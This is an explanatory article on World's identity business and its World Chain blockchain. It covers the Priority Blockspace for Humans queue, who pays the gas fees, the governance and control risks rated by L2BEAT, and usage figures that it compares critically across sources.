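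- **Tinder** used World ID partly to check ages in Japan. An executive said it had cut a process of about half an hour to two minutes.
- **DocuSign** was adding it as a premium feature for signatures.
- **Okta and Vercel**, which make tools for businesses and developers, were working on ways to confirm that a human had approved an AI system's actions.
- **Musicians** could use a "Concert Kit" to reserve tickets for verified people.

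Apps will pay World a fee for these checks, according to Biometric Update, so the company had settled on a way to earn money from identity. But it had few users in the markets where it hoped to sell. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that only about 1.1 million of the 17.9 million people with a World ID were in North America.

In September 2026, World released a free toolkit that other developers can use to build private age and identity checks for phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). In October it launched a package for banks that combines the World ID app, the Zoom tool and a service that lets an AI agent present proofs on a person's behalf. Abrams noted that World did not name any bank using the package.

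World named several "design partners", including Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and Pantera Capital. Bain's crypto arm had bought WLD in a $135 million sale in May 2025, and Pantera had led a $52.5 million purchase in July 2026, according to Torpey. Because Bain and Pantera have a stake in the product, their trying it out is weak evidence that others will want it.

World's sales material for employers begins with an offer to install an Orb in the office. This could work better than another Orb in a café, because it brings in whole groups of colleagues who can then recognize each other's badges. It may also raise the question of consent again. The Kenyan and Philippine authorities objected that gifts of tokens influenced people's consent, and many employees would find a request from their boss harder to refuse than tokens.

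## World Chain and its priority for verified people

World also offered people a reason to visit an Orb that did not depend on outside partners. On World Chain, the blockchain it opened on the day of the San Francisco event, Orb-verified people were to get free transactions and priority over other users, although the priority system did not start working until eight months later.

### Blocks, gas and layer 2s

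A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. They add new transactions in batches called blocks, and users pay a fee, called gas, to have theirs processed. Each block has limited room, so when more transactions arrive than will fit, the users who offer the highest fees usually go first, and everyone else waits or pays more.

World Chain is a layer 2, a blockchain that takes work off a larger one, in this case Ethereum. Its own computers process the transactions and publish the data on Ethereum, where outsiders can check it. A sequencer receives the transactions, decides their order and produces a block every two seconds.

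World Chain runs on the OP Stack, a set of open-source software from Optimism. Optimism is also the organization behind OP Mainnet, the layer 2 on which the project previously ran.

### Outgrowing OP Mainnet

The project moved more than 2 million users onto OP Mainnet in 2023, according to Optimism's *From App to Chain* (2025). On 17 April 2024 it announced that it would build its own chain. Worldcoin's *Introducing World Chain* reported that its users accounted for about 44% of OP Mainnet's activity. By July the foundation claimed more than half, with peaks above 80% that at times exceeded "the practical limits of the chain", according to The Block's *Worldcoin Foundation launches World Chain developer preview ahead of mainnet* (2024). The foundation expected World Chain to handle about twice as much work as OP Mainnet before fees began to rise.

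Optimism's *Welcoming World Chain to the Superchain* (2024) attributed network congestion and high fees to bots, and presented priority for verified people as the remedy. But by the project's own figures, Worldcoin's users generated most of the traffic at OP Mainnet's busiest moments. Putting them ahead of bots would have done little to help, because they were mainly competing with one another. They needed more capacity, which a separate chain could provide without a priority rule.

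The project kept using Optimism's software, the OP Stack. Chains built on it pay the Optimism Foundation 2.5% of their sequencer revenue, according to Blockworks.

World Chain opened on 17 October 2024, later than planned. *Worldcoin, Sam Altman’s eye-scanning crypto project, announces its own blockchain* (Rowe, 2024) gave the expected date as mid-2024. On 9 July, the foundation let a limited number of developers try a preview and still expected to open the chain that summer.

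### Fifteen million accounts

World's press release described "the migration of over 15 million World ID holders" to the new chain. Slaughter and Hurwitz were more careful in *World Chain is open to the world!*, a post for Alchemy, which runs much of the chain's infrastructure. They wrote that about 15 million World ID holders and World App users had moved or were still moving.

Most of those 15 million people had never been to an Orb. Only 6.9 million, or 46%, were Orb-verified at the launch. Alchemy's Coombs (2025) explains in *Priority blockspace for humans on World Chain* that anyone who downloads World App receives a World ID and can choose to verify it later. Rowe had already confused the two groups in April, reporting that 10 million people had "enlisted their eyeballs". Worldcoin had announced only that 10 million had created a World ID and a wallet, and that "millions" had used an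 Orb.

World Chain had 11,508 active users on its first day, according to figures Qureshi cited from the data service Dune Analytics. That was fewer than one for every thousand accounts that were supposed to move to the chain. The same figures put transactions in the first 24 hours at 737,928, an average of 64 per active user. Few people make that many transactions by hand in a day, so either bots made many of them or the user count missed many people.

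Some of the early activity was speculation. Two joke currencies, World Moondeng and Bowser, each reached a market value of $3.4 million within about a day.

### How the priority queue works

The queue's full name is Priority Blockspace for Humans (PBH). World's developer documentation for the new chain described PBH as still "being worked on". It was on a test network by March 2025, when Flashbots, a company that helped build it, invited questions from developers. It reached the main network in the week of 26 June 2025, according to Coombs.

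The project still publishes its technical documents under the old name. Worldcoin's *World Chain Specs* describes a process with six main steps:

1. The user's phone prepares a transaction and a World ID proof to go with it. The proof includes a short fingerprint of the transaction, so nobody can copy the proof and attach it to a different one.
2. The phone also sends a number calculated from its secret, as it does for any app, but here the month, the year and a counter, such as "June 2025, number 4", replace the app's identifier. Each count therefore gives a different one-time number, and an outsider cannot tell that two of them came from the same person.
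3. A program called the block builder checks the proof. It also checks that the date is current, that the counter is below the monthly limit and that nobody has used the one-time number before.
4. The builder puts the approved transactions at the top of the block, up to a fixed share of its capacity. Any that don't fit wait for the next block. If there are too few to fill the share, ordinary transactions take the remaining space.
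5. Within the reserved share, the transactions with the highest fees go first.
6. If the builder is offline, too slow or produces an invalid block, the sequencer uses a block with the normal ordering instead.

The specification includes an example with ten transactions. Four of them, here labelled G to J, come from verified people.

| Place in block | Normal order | Order with PBH |
|---|---|---|
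| 1 | A, $0.04 | G, $0.02 (verified) |
| 2 | B, $0.04 | H, $0.02 (verified) |
| 3 | C, $0.03 | I, $0.01 (verified) |
| 4 | D, $0.03 | J, $0.01 (verified) |
| 5 | E, $0.03 | A, $0.04 |
| 6 | F, $0.02 | B, $0.04 |
| 7 | G, $0.02 (verified) | C, $0.03 |
| 8 | H, $0.02 (verified) | D, $0.03 |
| 9 | I, $0.01 (verified) | E, $0.03 |
| 10 | J, $0.01 (verified) | F, $0.02 |

Under PBH, the verified people who pay one or two cents go ahead of users who pay four. F pays as much as G and H but drops from sixth place to last.

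All ten transactions fit in this block, so PBH changes only their order. If the block had room for only six transactions of equal size, A to F would fill it in the normal order, and all four verified people would have to wait. With PBH, the verified people's transactions would get in along with A and B, while C to F would wait. The verified transactions would take up 67% of the block, just under the software's default limit of 70%.

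The order of transactions in a block can matter even when the block has room for all of them. A trading bot that detects a large pending purchase can buy first, then sell at a profit after the purchase raises the price. A verified person's transaction is harder to get ahead of when it is near the top of the block.

A World ID proof shows only that a registered person's credential approved the transaction, not that a human decided to make it. A verified trader could let a bot use their credential, or pay to use other people's. The monthly limit makes this less worthwhile, because a bot that trades thousands of times a day would use up one person's allowance almost at once.

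### How many priority transactions a person gets

The documentation gives inconsistent figures for that allowance, and the limit in force is unclear. Worldcoin's *PBH Validation* gives an example in which a limit of 29 allows 30 transactions a month. But it also requires the counter, which starts at zero, to be below the limit, so a limit of 29 would allow only 29 transactions. An older document, World Chain's *Lifecycle of a PBH Transaction*, uses 50 a month as its example.

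Even 29 would be enough for most people. Tiago Sada, the head of product at Tools for Humanity, told Blockworks that most casual users made only a couple of transactions a month. The average in mid-2025 was higher, at about seven a month, but still well below 29. That average is based on Coombs's count of about 35 million user operations a month, each an instruction from a wallet such as World App, and Optimism's count of 5.17 million monthly users.

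### Who pays for the free gas

World's developer documentation said that the World Foundation would at first fund the allowance for free transactions and that the project's governance would later set it. Coombs reported in 2025 that World App was paying its users' gas fees.

The project wanted other users to cover the cost eventually. In the April 2024 statement that Rowe quoted, the company said it would look for a balance in which "fees from bots and power users" paid for the gas of casual users. The documentation described two ways to provide the allowance: an app could pay the fee for any user who supplied a World ID proof, or the chain could charge verified people nothing and recover the difference from everyone else. World App's sponsorship resembles the first method. In June 2025, Alchemy and Tools for Humanity were still exploring changes to the fee system that would keep costs low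 for people and charge bots appropriately.

The plan to use bots' fees to pay for everyone else depends on bots staying on the chain. Priority Blockspace for Humans (PBH) makes the chain less attractive to them, since a bot can no longer buy the first place in a block if enough verified people want it. If the bots leave, the queue will be shorter, but there will be less money to pay for the remaining users.

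World Chain appears to collect little in fees. In February 2026 Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, reported that 97% of the income of Optimism's public goods fund came from one chain, Base. World Chain and all the other contributors together supplied about 3%. Base is so large that any other chain's share would be small, so the percentage doesn't show how much World Chain earned. But it suggests that a high number of cheap transactions had not produced much revenue.

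### Who can change or stop the chain

In July 2024 the foundation said World Chain was meant to be open to all and "independently governed by its community". Two years after the launch, a few organizations still controlled it, according to L2BEAT's *World Chain*, an independent assessment from autumn 2026.

L2BEAT rates layer 2s by how far they have moved away from central control, and it described World Chain as "not even" Stage 0. This rating needs some care. L2BEAT was still reviewing whether the chain met a requirement about publicly available software, and it says that its stages measure maturity and not security. The details of who holds which powers are more useful:

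- **Changing the rules.** Three of the eight signers of an account called Alchemy Multisig 1 can replace the contracts that hold users' deposits on Ethereum, with no delay. The change would take effect before users had time to withdraw their money. In September 2026 L2BEAT recorded that the number of signatures required had fallen from five to three.
- **Reporting balances.** Only one approved entity can report the state of the chain to Ethereum, and only that entity can formally challenge a false report. Anyone can use the published data to spot a false report, but outsiders cannot block it. L2BEAT lists possible theft of funds as a critical risk. The reporting entity also puts down a deposit of zero, so it has no stake to lose.
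- **Stopping withdrawals.** Optimism's foundation, its security council and a single Optimism account can each pause withdrawals, although a pause expires after three months if nobody renews it. Withdrawals also freeze if the approved entity stops reporting.

If the sequencer leaves out a transaction, the sender can submit it through Ethereum and force it onto the chain within 12 hours. This does not protect users from a hostile change to the contracts, which can happen immediately.

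Alchemy runs World Chain's sequencer and groups World App's transactions together before they go into a block. The account that can replace the contracts also bears Alchemy's name. Nothing suggests that Alchemy has abused this position, but World Chain's users have to trust the company much as a bank's customers trust the bank. Ethereum's security does not remove that need.

Outsiders can check PBH only in part. Coombs says the World ID proofs always go onto the chain, so anyone can see whether the builder put verified transactions in the right place. But pending transactions stay with the sequencer, according to Chainstack, which sells access to blockchains, so outsiders cannot see which ones the sequencer left out of a block.

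### How much people use it

Optimism's 2025 article gives two sets of totals for World Chain. Near the top it lists 600 million transactions and 1.1 billion user operations, and further down, more than 275 million transactions and more than 200 million user operations. Both transaction totals might be right if the larger one includes the project's time on OP Mainnet. But both user operation totals are labeled "all-time", even though one is more than five times the other.

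Coombs, citing L2BEAT, put World Chain's typical rate in mid-2025 at more than 25 user operations a second. Assuming a constant 25 a second from the chain's launch until Optimism published the article gives a rough total of 670 million, which is not close to either of Optimism's figures.

The rate has since fallen. L2BEAT's *World Chain* showed 20.4 operations a second in an earlier, undated copy and 11.41, or about a million a day, in autumn 2026. Each figure covers a single day, so neither is a reliable average, but the latest is less than half the typical rate of mid-2025, even though the number of Orb-verified people had grown from 13 million to nearly 18 million.

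Estimates of the money on the chain vary widely depending on what they count. L2BEAT put it at $486 million in autumn 2026, including tokens that sit unused in people's wallets. DefiLlama, a data site that counts money deposited in financial apps such as exchanges and lending services, put it at $26.3 million in April, according to Dwellir, another seller of blockchain access. On these figures, only about a twentieth of the money was deposited in such apps. That fits a chain whose users mostly collect tokens and keep them or send them to each other, and it offers weak support for a plan that relies on fees from heavy traders.

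Counts of active addresses can make the chain look less used than it is. World App does not usually send a user's instruction to the chain as a separate transaction. Alchemy's software, called a bundler, collects these instructions, known as user operations, from many wallets and submits them together from its own address. If a thousand people claim their tokens and the bundler packs the claims into 20 transactions from three addresses, a count of senders will show three active users instead of a thousand. If Dune counted senders, this may partly explain the low number of users on launch day. Counting user operations avoids this problem, but one busy person or bot can produce hundreds of them.

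### Whether PBH still matters

PBH is still part of the chain's software. Worldcoin's *World Chain*, the front page of the project's code, lists it as a key feature, and Worldcoin's *CLI Reference*, the manual for the current software, has a setting for the maximum share reserved for verified transactions. The default is 70%, but it is unclear how much of that share these transactions fill.

PBH matters most when blocks are full. According to the launch press release, as reported by Deka in *World Chain Launches Priority Blockspace for Humans to Support 13M Verified Users*, it switches on automatically during congestion. The specification has no such switch and applies the rule to every block, but a half-empty block has room for everyone's transactions anyway.

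Full blocks have probably become rarer since PBH arrived, because traffic has fallen by more than half and the developers have been working to increase capacity. The Block's *World Chain becomes first production L2 to ship streaming Block Access Lists* (2026) reported on an upgrade, due on 17 August 2026, that lets computers check many transactions at once while a block is still being built. Coombs found that half of the transactions sent through Alchemy's bundler reached a block within three seconds and 95% within four, about as fast as those that users sent directly. With waits that short, priority is worth very little to someone who only wants to claim some tokens.
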